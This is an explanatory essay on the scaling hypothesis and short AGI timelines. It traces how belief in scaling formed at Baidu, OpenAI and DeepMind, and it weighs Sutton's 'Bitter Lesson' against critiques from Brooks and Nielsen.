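# The scaling-centred worldview behind short AGI timelines

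## What the view claims and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. Forecasts of its arrival range from a few years to many decades. People who expect it within about ten years, often within five, have what the field calls short timelines. Many of them share a picture of how AI progress works: researchers already have learning methods that improve with more data and more calculation, companies can pay for far more of both, and the resulting systems will reach AGI without a fundamentally new idea. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, call the holders of this view "scaling maximalists" and give their expected date for AGI as the late 2020s or early 2030s.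 (Language models drafted most of the review's prose; the human authors directed and checked it.)

### Training a language model

The debate centres on large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random.

In pretraining, the first and broadest phase, a developer runs the network over text containing trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then shifts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next, without anyone writing in rules of grammar or facts of history.

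The loss measures how far off the predictions are. If the network gave the correct token a probability of *p*, the surprise at that token is −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit when *p* is one half and 8 bits when *p* is 1/256. The loss is the average surprise over a large body of text. (Many papers use natural logarithms and report the loss in nats, each about 1.44 bits.) *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by Gwern Branwen that gave the view much of its vocabulary, uses bits per character. A network that gives all 256 values of a byte the same probability scores 8. One that has learned how often each letter and the space occur scores about 5, and people who do the same guessing task score closer to 0.7.

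After pretraining, developers refine the model, and the most relevant technique here is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For mathematics problems and code, the score can come from an automatic check of whether the answer matches the known one or the program passes its tests. Essays have no such check, so developers rely on human preferences or similar judgements.

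A developer can also use more computation when a model is running, known as inference compute, to let it write out intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports particularly large gains from inference compute on complex problems in mathematics, software and science. It also finds that improvements increasingly come from work after pretraining, although more compute in pretraining still helps.

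A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but it can still learn a task from the text it is given. Researchers call this in-context learning. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, gives an early example in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). Around the time of GPT-2, he saw a model continue a list of house sizes and prices with a passable linear regression, though it had not been trained on that exact problem. Continual learning is the more demanding ability to retain and build on what is learned over weeks or months of use. Patel's example is a video editor who becomes far more useful after spending six months learning his tastes and his audience's.

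### Measuring inputs and results

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication. Gwern puts the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest training runs of 2025 likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's article *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That is about 300 times the compute used to train GPT-3. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or another score, to compute, model size or data.

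A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across many academic subjects, GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020. Sarma and colleagues report that several models had passed 86% by 2024, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. Instead of a percentage, some newer measures use a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete.

Loss, benchmark scores and usefulness at work are separate quantities. A scaling law can predict a model's loss, but inferring its benchmark scores from that loss, or its ability to do a job from those scores, requires further evidence or assumptions. Much of the disagreement about timelines is about how reliable these inferences are.

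The definition of AGI matters for a similar reason. The one above is close to that in OpenAI's charter, though the charter does not limit economically valuable work to cognitive work. Some forecasters set a higher bar, requiring systems to match the best human professionals in virtually every cognitive task. Others define their target by its effects, as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Sarma and colleagues show how much forecasts can depend on the wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

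They also distinguish between when a capability first exists, perhaps inside one laboratory, when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when it measurably affects the economy. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. From here on, "short timelines" refers to when the capability first exists.

### Six beliefs

The scaling-centred view is a package, and its parts are easier to examine one at a time:

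1. General methods that use more compute beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge.
2. Predicting text or other data well enough requires understanding what the data describe.
3. Performance improves regularly as compute grows.
4. The abilities that current systems lack will come without fundamentally new ideas.
5. Gains on benchmarks show real gains in capability.
6. Compute, and the investment that pays for it, will keep growing.

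These six beliefs are logically independent, so someone can give up one and keep the other five. For example, someone might accept that performance improves regularly with compute but expect the money to run out in two years. Someone else might be sure that the right sort of benchmark measures real skill but think that the remaining skills need a new kind of network. Gwern describes a similar split in his own thinking. He found the argument from prediction to understanding "logically impeccable", but it had never convinced him that a real network would achieve understanding, because the necessary text might not exist or the necessary model might be impossibly large.

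The beliefs are connected in practice. Companies buy compute partly because they expect it to produce better models, so a long run of poor results would also weaken the case for continued investment. But this connection is causal, and each claim still needs its own evidence.

### The strong and weak scaling hypotheses

Gwern wrote his essay in response to GPT-3 and distinguished two positions that both give compute a central role.

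The strong scaling hypothesis holds that once developers have a scalable architecture, they "can simply train ever larger" networks on varied data and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. A scalable architecture is a neural network design that developers can enlarge and apply fairly uniformly to many kinds of problem. The proposed mechanism is optimisation, in which training pushes the network towards whatever lowers its error over all the data at once. When the data are varied enough, general skills become the easiest way to do that. On this hypothesis, a powerful network is a weak one scaled up, much as a human brain resembles a scaled-up primate brain.

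The weak scaling hypothesis is that AGI needs a great deal of compute and also several algorithms not yet invented. Gwern, an outsider, attributed this view to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. In his reading, DeepMind expected to reproduce the abilities of a mammalian brain module by module, working separately on problems such as exploration and long-term memory. Each module would be large and costly, and could scale once it existed, but researchers would have to invent and tune the modules "piece by piece". Gwern guessed that this would take another decade or two if all went well.

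The weak and strong hypotheses differ over what remains to be invented. A supporter of the weak hypothesis can still want bigger computers as much as anyone, partly because they speed up the search for the right algorithms.

### Continuation and sufficiency

"Scaling works" can mean two things. The continuation claim is that more compute and data will keep improving models at scales people can actually reach. The sufficiency claim is that scaling will be enough to reach AGI without fundamentally new ideas. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between whether the trajectory continues and whether it leads to the right destination. They then treat both questions as a single dispute between a camp that affirms both claims and one that expects "plateau and insufficiency".

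That grouping hides an important position, held by Ilya Sutskever, which accepts continuation but rejects sufficiency. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and later co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence. In 2020, Gwern named him among the people at OpenAI who believed in the scaling hypothesis. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever said that the field had to return to fundamental research instead of building ever-larger models, and many took this to mean that scaling was over. Two days after its first report, The Decoder (2025) added his clarification that current methods will keep delivering improvements and will not stall, but that "something important" will still be missing.

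Sutskever already expects the next model to be better, so evidence for continuation cannot settle an argument with someone like him. He and a scaling maximalist could agree on every forecast of next year's loss and still differ by many years on AGI. Most public argument about whether AI is "hitting a wall" concerns continuation, but *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) defines the scaling view by sufficiency, the claim that current architectures may be enough, given more compute, more data and better training.

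### The package in one person's words

In a February 2026 conversation with Patel, Amodei endorsed nearly all of this view and gave probabilities. He has believed since a memo he wrote in 2017 that clever new techniques matter little compared with a few inputs, including compute, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training and an objective that keeps working at any scale. He said that pretraining is still producing gains and that RL now follows the same pattern. By his account, scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rise with the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points.

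He appealed to history when discussing the abilities that models lack. Critics once said that models could handle syntax but not meaning, or that they could not reason, and he thinks those barriers disappeared as models grew. Continual learning may be another such case or a real obstacle; he sees a good chance of solving it within a year or two, and suspects that AI can get most of the way without it. He called benchmarks imperfect but cited the rise in scores on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, from around 15% to between 65 and 70% in fifteen months. He estimated that the industry's compute grows roughly threefold a year and said that the size of the economy will eventually limit it. He hardly mentioned the belief that prediction requires understanding. His closest remark was that early models generalised poorly when their training text was narrow and much better once it covered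 the wider internet.

His forecasts concern what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", a large population of AI systems with intellectual abilities at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners. This is a higher bar than AGI as defined above. He put the chance of reaching it within ten years at 90%, and later in the same conversation spoke of 95 or 99%. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to three years. He expected AI to handle software engineering from end to end, including the choice of technical direction, in one or two years. These are the judgements of an executive whose company sells the technology, and he offered no model to support them.

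Amodei also explained his remaining 10% of doubt. About half covers events that would delay anyone, such as turmoil inside several AI companies or an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the factories where most advanced chips are made. The rest is doubt about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery on the order of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. Patel objected that people improve at both sorts of task, so an emphasis on verification suggests that the models do not really generalise. Amodei answered that Anthropic already sees models generalise substantially from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, which is why he is almost sure. If that generalisation falls short, models would master everything that can be checked and only part of the rest.

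## How the view formed inside AI laboratories, 2016 to 2020

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a small non-profit laboratory. Few researchers at the time saw larger neural networks as the main route to AGI, and OpenAI's founders talked more about talent and ideas than about scale. By the summer of 2020, scaling was OpenAI's central bet, and the laboratory had changed its legal form to pay for it.

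Much of the evidence for how this happened comes from emails that became public because of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2024) published a selection to show that Musk, a co-founder, had himself wanted a for-profit company. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines such emails with others from the court case. Both sides had reason to select material that helped them, and OpenAI has accused Musk of cherry-picking from the private journal of its co-founder Greg Brockman. But the technical passages had less bearing on the lawsuit and were written before anyone knew how the bet would turn out. Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, has described the period in detail in interviews, but only years later and with hindsight.

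### Forerunners

The hardware argument is older than OpenAI. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that AI research had stalled for thirty of its first fifty years because its computers were too weak. As Gwern recounts the forecast, powerful enough supercomputers would exist early, but their owners would reserve them for work such as physics simulations, so AI researchers would have to wait for cheap machines. Moravec expected affordable computers to have power somewhere between that of a lizard's brain and a mouse's in the 2010s, and to rival the human brain in the 2020s.

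Gwern counts it in Moravec's favour that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, needed only two graphics cards with a list price of $500 each. He also names Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, among the few who expected neural networks to go so far. But Gwern drew up his list in 2020, when it was easier to pick out the forecasts that had held up. A hardware forecast also doesn't specify what program to run.

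### Speech recognition at Baidu

In an interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), Amodei says he formed his view gradually between 2014 and 2017. In his first AI job, in Andrew Ng's group at the Chinese internet company Baidu, he was asked to build the best speech recogniser he could. He didn't need a new idea to publish, as an academic would have, and he had plenty of data and graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train neural networks. He therefore tried the simplest changes: more layers, longer training and more data. The results improved very consistently. At first he assumed this was peculiar to speech.

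His colleagues at Baidu later tested how general it was. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each training set into random subsets, each about twice the size of the last, and searched for the best model size as the data grew. The project used roughly 50 years of GPU time. In all four domains the error followed a power law,

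ε(*m*) ≈ α*m*^β,

where *m* is the amount of training data, α is a constant that depends on the problem, and β is a negative number that sets how steeply the error falls. Theory had mostly predicted a β of −0.5 or −1. The measured values lay between −0.07 and −0.35. At −0.35, halving the error takes about seven times as much data, and at −0.07 it takes about 20,000 times as much.

Hestness and colleagues also found that a better architecture lowered the whole error curve but did not change its slope. If that holds generally, a better design gives a one-off gain, while more data keeps reducing error. Amodei seems to disagree. He told Patel that an older recurrent network would have a different slope from a transformer, the architecture behind the GPT models. Hestness and colleagues expected the curves to flatten at both ends. With very little data a model can hardly do better than guessing,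 and with enough data its error should level off at a floor that no model can beat.

They recommended their curves for finding faults in models, setting accuracy targets and planning computer systems, and did not extrapolate to AGI.

### Sutskever's emails

Amodei remembers Ilya Sutskever telling him, when they met shortly before OpenAI started, that "the models, they just want to learn". In Sutskever's view, researchers had to give the models good data and enough room, and remove obstacles. Amodei took this to mean that what he had seen in speech recognition applied generally.

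Sutskever sounded much more cautious in writing. "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas", he wrote to Musk in February 2016. He added that computers might also be too slow, but nobody could tell. He thought large clusters were worth having but mattered less than ideas, which came from top people. He listed learning without labels, transferring skills between tasks and learning over a lifetime among the unsolved problems, and he thought the field was doing badly at language.

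Sixteen months later, in June 2017, his emphasis had changed, and he wrote that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly". He argued that a big cluster had once let a laboratory run many experiments at once but not speed up a single large one, so university groups could compete with Google. Now that engineers could combine hundreds of processors in one training run, he argued, a laboratory without a cluster of that size would fall behind.

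In a July email, he argued that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been right and had only lacked modern hardware. He thought AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". But he also listed several missing ideas, including how to build curious systems and how to make a system discover the causes of things. He expected researchers to find the right algorithms once they could run the relevant experiments in seven to ten days, much as physicists would learn how the universe works if they had a big enough particle accelerator. This view is closer to what Gwern later called the weak scaling hypothesis than to the strong one.

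Some of his forecasts in that email were far off. He wrote that within three years robotics should be completely solved, AI should prove a long-standing mathematical conjecture, and AI programs should consistently win programming competitions. None of this had happened by July 2020. His forecast of convincing chatbots in the same period was more accurate.

### The sentiment neuron

In 2017, between the cautious email and the confident ones, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever published *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network solely to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. Such a network processes text step by step and carries a running summary forward. Training took about a month on four GPUs. They gave the network no labels for whether a review was favourable, then fitted a simple classifier to its internal state to test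 whether it had learned the difference anyway.

The network had learned to represent sentiment, and almost all of the information was in one of its 4,096 units. A threshold on that unit alone classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% using all the units. When the researchers fixed the unit at a positive value, the network wrote mostly favourable reviews, and at a negative value it wrote mostly unfavourable ones. On another standard test of film reviews, their classifier scored 91.8%, compared with 90.2% for an ensemble of 30 models, and it needed only a few hundred labelled examples to beat every earlier result.

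This was encouraging for people inclined to think that prediction leads to understanding, because the network had learned a fairly abstract property of text by guessing bytes. But Radford and colleagues had chosen product reviews as training text because they resembled the test material, and the method did less well on other material. On Yelp reviews of businesses, a ten-thousand-fold increase in labelled examples raised accuracy by little more than one percentage point, and the method did slightly worse than a basic classifier that counts short word sequences. They called this a "capacity ceiling". The network also did poorly at judging how closely two image captions were related. They attributed these results partly to the narrow training text, since product reviews rarely discuss hospitality or the atmosphere of a restaurant. The ceiling appeared when more labelled data was used with a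 fixed network, so it did not show what a larger network trained on more varied text could do.

### Dota and the robot hand

OpenAI's showpiece projects in 2017 involved the video game Dota 2 and a robot hand. Dota 2 is played by two teams of five, but OpenAI began with a simpler one-on-one version. Its program learned by reinforcement learning through self-play, competing against versions of itself so that its opponent was always about as strong as it was. In a June update, Sutskever reported that each experiment used more than a thousand processor cores, that more compute improved performance, and that the full game would need experiments at least ten times larger. By mid-July the program had beaten a tester ranked in the top 30 in North America, although odd tactics could still defeat it. On 11 August it beat the world's best one-on-one players, and Musk wrote that night, "This is the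 triggering event."

OpenAI Five, the system for the full game, combined a standard RL algorithm with a large but simple network. Gwern quotes Brockman recalling that the team expected progress to stop but "never seemed to hit a wall". Games suit this method because the program can play as many matches as computing power allows, and every match has a clear winner.

OpenAI lacked a large supply of real experience for its robot hand, Dactyl, so it trained the controller in simulation, randomly varying the simulated conditions across millions of versions. According to Gwern, the network learned to probe whatever hand it was controlling and adjust to it while running, without changing its weights. He considers this an early example of learning to learn that came from variety and scale.

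In the emails, the robotics work looks slower and less tidy. In June 2017 Sutskever was relying on a new training algorithm he described as "non-obvious, simple, and effective", a different approach from adding compute. In July he said that the simulated hand could solve a Rubik's cube and that the physical one would do so in September. In December 2018 Altman still planned to release that demonstration the following quarter. Amodei recalls that many people saw robotics as a counterexample to scaling. He thought it only lacked data, and says he saw the usual pattern in the data that existed.

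In January 2018, before OpenAI had GPT-1, its leaders already had short timelines, but they were still betting on self-play among competing agents rather than on language. Brockman told Musk in an email that self-play gave the laboratory a credible path, and that Dota and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had validated it. He also said that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years.

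### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei gave his memo the title "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" and meant it to cover games and robotics as well as language. As he recalled it to Patel in 2026, he listed about seven things that matter:

1. the amount of raw compute;
2. the quantity of data;
3. the quality of the data and the breadth of their distribution;
4. the length of training;
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching a goal in RL;
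6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network stable so that training on a large scale does not break down.

Most of the list would have been familiar to anyone who had tuned a speech recogniser, but it was bold to dismiss everything not on it.

Amodei dates the memo to 2017, but he also says that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote it, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018. Two other remarks favour 2017. He says Alec Radford was working on GPT-1 that year, so he may have meant an internal version, and he says that Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which has a similar thesis, came a couple of years after the memo. Neither year is certain without a dated copy. The date matters a little because a 2017 memo would rest mainly on evidence from speech, games and robotics, while a 2018 memo could also draw on GPT-1.

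Amodei was still unsure where scaling would lead after he wrote the memo. He says that in 2019 he put the chance at about 50%, which he thought was far higher than almost anyone else's estimate.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

GPT-1 was a transformer that Radford trained to predict the next token. With a little further training, called fine-tuning, it could take on tasks such as translation or working out what a pronoun refers to. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that GPT-1 had made his abstract conviction a firm one, and that a good language model had seemed to him "halfway to everywhere".

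GPT-1's training text was still narrow, as Radford and colleagues' product reviews had been. Amodei recalls that it was about a billion words of fiction. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI gathered web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to, and Amodei credits this wider text with better generalisation. So the lesson inside OpenAI was about breadth as well as size, which matches the third item in Amodei's memo.

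Altman's update to Musk in December 2018 came in the middle of this change. He opened with Dota and the robot hand, then reported fast progress on language and said he hoped to generate short stories and build a good dialogue bot in the next year.

In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models. Several months earlier, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) had built on the Baidu work to predict error from model size and data size together. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) describes OpenAI's language-modelling findings as very similar to that line of research, though at a much larger scale. OpenAI differed from the others by then spending millions of dollars to train a larger model.

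GPT-3 appeared in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters (weights), 117 times as many as GPT-2, and Gwern estimated that it cost about $5 million to train. Its design was already old by the field's standards. Gwern had thought that returns were starting to fade and that further scaling would be hard to justify at around 100 billion parameters, but the loss stayed on its trend. GPT-3 could also do in-context learning across many tasks, which GPT-2 had barely managed. Gwern knew of no one who had made a numerical prediction of when that ability would appear. Amodei likewise recalls that the average loss was highly predictable, but the arrival of a particular skill, such as arithmetic, was not.

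### Paying for the computers

Money had been a worry at OpenAI from the beginning. In November 2015 Musk wanted to announce a commitment of $1 billion, because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI computing with a list price of $60 million for $10 million over three years. Musk objected to a clause that obliged OpenAI to promote Microsoft's products, and Microsoft removed it.

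In its later account of the dispute, OpenAI states that its leaders realised in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year. Emails from that year also show an expectation of rising costs, but the sums are lower. In July, Sutskever estimated that the hardware would cost less than $10 billion in total, with spending that would have to grow exponentially. His immediate request was to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5–6 million to run for a year. Musk used the phrase "billions per year" in an email in December 2018, ten months after he had left the board, in which he gave OpenAI no chance of mattering without such sums. OpenAI has an interest in the earlier date because the need for capital is its main defence for moving away from a pure non-profit.

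Some evidence from the time supports that defence. In July 2017 Brockman and Sutskever were already discussing a for-profit structure and a merger with the chip company Cerebras. Six months later Brockman reported that potential backers had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. By then Musk had demanded majority ownership and control, and negotiations had failed. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a capped-profit company, controlled by the original non-profit, which could take investors' money but limited their returns. Altman had been arranging to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft since at least December 2018, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019.

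Gwern's explanation is that OpenAI lacked a patron like Google, so it had to earn the money to scale. Impressive results would attract funding for more compute, which would produce the next results. This also made the belief in scaling harder to abandon, because the company's finances now depended on it.

### DeepMind and Google Brain

Google had more of the resources OpenAI was trying to buy. Sutskever estimated in July 2017 that Google Brain, the company's research group in California, had around 100,000 GPUs, and that DeepMind had borrowed 5,000 of them for AlphaGo. Google researchers had also invented the transformer, yet OpenAI built GPT-3 before Google built a comparable model.

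Gwern's answer in 2020 was that neither Google Brain nor DeepMind believed in scaling as Sutskever and Amodei did. He thought Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on a speculative model unless it saw a use for it in a product such as Google Translate. He attributed the weak scaling hypothesis to DeepMind, which would put large amounts of compute into a design once that design had proved able to solve a hard problem, as with its Go and StarCraft programs. But DeepMind had Google's money, so it had no reason to risk the company on one idea. By contrast, OpenAI could never have outspent DeepMind on the same approach, so it had little to lose by trying a different one.

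Gwern pointed out that by late October 2020, five months after GPT-3, nobody had trained a comparable model even a tenth as large. But training and publishing such a model takes time, so its absence after five months is weak evidence about what people believed. Sutskever's estimates fit Gwern's picture somewhat better. He estimated that DeepMind allotted 50 GPUs to each researcher, which suits many separate experiments, and that Google used about a hundred times the normal compute to search for a better classifier architecture. However, Sutskever was guessing about rival labs, and Gwern was also an outsider.

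People at DeepMind had also noticed abilities appearing without anyone designing them. Gwern quotes Matthew Botvinick, a researcher there, as saying that systems with memory learn how to learn when reinforcement learning trains them on a series of related tasks. Botvinick said "it's something that just happens" whatever the architecture. He and the OpenAI researchers could have agreed about this and still planned very different research.

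### Results and conviction

Researchers did not need to believe in AGI to find the regular curves. Baidu's researchers found them while looking for a way to plan products, and *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* confirmed the pattern outside OpenAI. But Baidu did not make a comparable bet, so the curves cannot fully explain OpenAI's. Amodei does not know why he generalised from speech when others with similar evidence did not, and he told Patel that his obsession with the question "may just have been random".

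Conviction clearly shaped what OpenAI tried next. Sutskever was estimating the cost of the hardware for AGI when the laboratory's best game-playing system could still lose to unusual tactics. Conviction also shaped how researchers interpreted results. Believers in scaling could treat a large model's success as evidence for their view and still explain a robot's struggles as a lack of data. That explanation may well be right, but someone who can always give it will rarely count a failure against the theory. Later accounts also give most space to the approach that succeeded, which makes it easy to forget that OpenAI once described self-play among competing agents as its path to AGI.

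GPT-3 was a fairer test than most because OpenAI had identified a trend in advance, the run was expensive, and informed observers such as Gwern thought the curve might bend. OpenAI's belief in scaling led it to run the experiment but did not affect the resulting loss. The result was strong evidence for the continuation claim at that scale. It was much weaker evidence for sufficiency, even to Amodei, who recalls thinking in 2020 that GPT-3 had already captured much of the essence of language and wondering whether the next step should be RL instead of a still larger model.

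## The bitter lesson

The first of the six beliefs is that general methods using more compute beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. Its best-known statement, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), came from outside OpenAI. Rich Sutton, of the University of Alberta, helped found reinforcement learning and later shared the 2024 Turing Award for it. He reached much the same conclusion as Amodei's memo, but drew it from seventy years of AI research.

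### The argument

Sutton starts from the price of computing, which has fallen exponentially for decades. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every 18 months, a fixed budget buys four times as much after three years and about a hundred times as much after ten.

Sutton argues that most researchers work as if their computers will never get faster. When computing power is fixed, one of the few ways to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. This always helps at first, and it gives the researcher the satisfaction of understanding something.

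Hand-made knowledge later becomes a problem because it complicates a program and makes extra compute harder to use well. Researchers who have spent years on it are reluctant to start again, and their gains level off. Someone with a simpler method that can use the extra compute then overtakes them. Sutton names search and learning as two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit. A search program explores many possible actions and their consequences, while a learning program adjusts itself to data or experience.

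Sutton also expects the pattern to hold because the world is endlessly complex and researchers will never finish describing space, objects or other agents by hand. He argues that they should build in only the methods that can find and capture this complexity.

Sutton grants that knowledge and compute "need not run counter to each other", but he thinks they do in practice. His case therefore depends on the history of AI research.

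### Four cases

In chess, most researchers tried to use human understanding of the game to reduce the need for search. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with massive search on special hardware. But Deep Blue relied more on human knowledge than Sutton suggests. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, calls it a hybrid in his rough notes on the essay. It examined up to 200 million positions a second but judged them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge, including analysis of games that its predecessors had lost. One feature, about the value of a rook behind a pawn that might capture, was critical in the second game against Kasparov.

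Go followed about twenty years later. Programmers had again tried to avoid search by using human knowledge and special features of the game. The programs that overtook theirs combined large-scale search with a value function, learned through self-play, that estimated how good a position was. DeepMind's AlphaGo also learned from human games, but its successor AlphaZero started from the rules alone and played better.

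In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of unseen states and estimate from recordings how likely each state is to produce a given sound. These statistical systems won. Deep learning later improved on them with larger training sets, more computation and even less human knowledge.

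Early computer vision systems searched for edges, simple solid shapes called generalised cylinders, or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of distinctive points in an image. Neural networks that learn their own features replaced these systems. Sutton says modern networks keep only convolution and certain invariances, and this later became one of the main points of dispute.

### What Sutton did not claim

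Sutton gives no dates, only "ultimately" and "in the long run", and no formula for how performance improves with compute. He does not mention AGI. He does not discuss language models either, though OpenAI had announced GPT-2 a month earlier, and natural language processing comes up only once, in the passage about speech. He later said that the essay grew out of his long experience with symbolic AI, which tried to capture human knowledge in explicit rules, and was not a response to any recent result.

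Sutton's argument allows for new ideas from researchers, who had to invent hidden Markov models, convolution and self-play. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that "you need fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation.

The lesson is therefore compatible with both of Gwern's hypotheses. A supporter of the weak scaling hypothesis can accept it fully and still think several general algorithms remain to be invented. The lesson supports the sufficiency claim only if one also believes that the right algorithms already exist.

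### Human design in another place

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* about a week after Sutton's essay appeared. He argued that AI's successes still relied on human ingenuity, but in a different place.

Brooks's first example was convolution. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so once it has learned to detect a pattern in one corner, it can detect it anywhere. People designed it this way because they knew objects can appear anywhere in the frame. Brooks estimated that making a network learn this for itself would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

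Brooks made a similar point about data. One network trained for driving mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that error, because they know stop signs are red and can judge colour under changing light. Engineers might fix the fault by collecting and labelling a vast set of suitable pictures. Brooks thought this would build in knowledge just as much as programming a colour-correction stage would, and he called the claim that humans were out of the loop "sleight of hand".

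Sutton acknowledges convolution, but it fits awkwardly with his advice not to build in things like space and symmetries, because it builds in a spatial symmetry. So there is no sharp line between a general method and one that contains human knowledge.

Network designs still differ greatly in how much they assume. The transformer relies on attention, in which each element of the input gathers information from the others, using weights that the network computes from their content. Attention is also a human design, but it assumes less than convolution because it allows any element to matter to any other, rather than assuming that nearby pixels belong together. Developers now use much the same transformer blocks for text, images and proteins. That weakens Brooks's claim that most problems need their own network design, though people still choose the data and the training procedure.

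Brooks also thought that Sutton ignored cost. Training had become so expensive that only very large companies could afford it, and he did not think this was sustainable. He cited computer architects who reported that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty. Nielsen was more optimistic and guessed that compute per dollar might still grow a millionfold or more over the next few decades.

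Large training runs did become too expensive for university departments, but companies kept paying for them, and their largest runs kept growing. Brooks and Sutton were partly answering different questions. Sutton asked which methods perform best once compute is plentiful, while Brooks wanted to count everything required to get there.

### Cases outside the pattern

Sutton's four examples do not show how often general methods work best, and Nielsen lists problems that Sutton left out. Programmers build operating systems and pocket calculators from explicit instructions. In integer factorisation, the problem of splitting a whole number into its prime factors, better algorithms based on human understanding have brought far more progress than faster computers. Nielsen thinks that dismissing these examples as not being AI problems amounts to defining AI as whatever is difficult for traditional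 methods.

He also quotes two scientists who use machine learning in physics. Kyle Cranmer says some problems in lattice field theory, a way of simulating particle physics on a grid, are almost hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable when researchers build in the known symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggests that the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

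Rezende's rule explains both the essay's examples and the exceptions better than Sutton's unqualified version. Under this rule, much of the lesson still applies to AGI, because an AGI would need many skills that people have but cannot write down, such as recognising a face or judging whether an argument is convincing.

Nielsen's complaint that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred is harder to answer. He guesses, admittedly without evidence, that a program built like AlphaZero would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997 because the computers of the time were too slow. A researcher who wanted to beat Kasparov that year was right to use expert knowledge. If a knowledge-based method still leads in some field, a believer in the lesson can always reply that not enough time has passed.

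### AlphaFold

Protein structure prediction is a hard case for both sides. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and predicting the shape from the sequence had been an open problem for more than fifty years. In CASP, a blind test held every two years, entrants predict structures that laboratories have recently solved but not released. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the system that DeepMind entered in 2020. Its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

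DeepMind had built a lot of biology and geometry into the network. It processes the target sequence alongside those of related proteins, because positions that change together during evolution are often close together in the folded shape. It also keeps an array with an entry for every pair of amino acids. The distances among any three points must form a possible triangle, so the network updates each pair's entry using the entries for the other two sides of the triangles that include that pair. A later stage uses a form of attention whose output does not depend on the protein's orientation in space.

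Learning was just as important. DeepMind trained the network on experimentally determined structures, then trained it again on those structures plus the network's most confident predictions for about 350,000 other sequences. Older methods that simulated the physical forces contained more explicit theory, but their calculations were intractable even for moderately sized proteins. AlphaFold's win over them fits Sutton's pattern, although its designers built far more structure into the network than he recommends.

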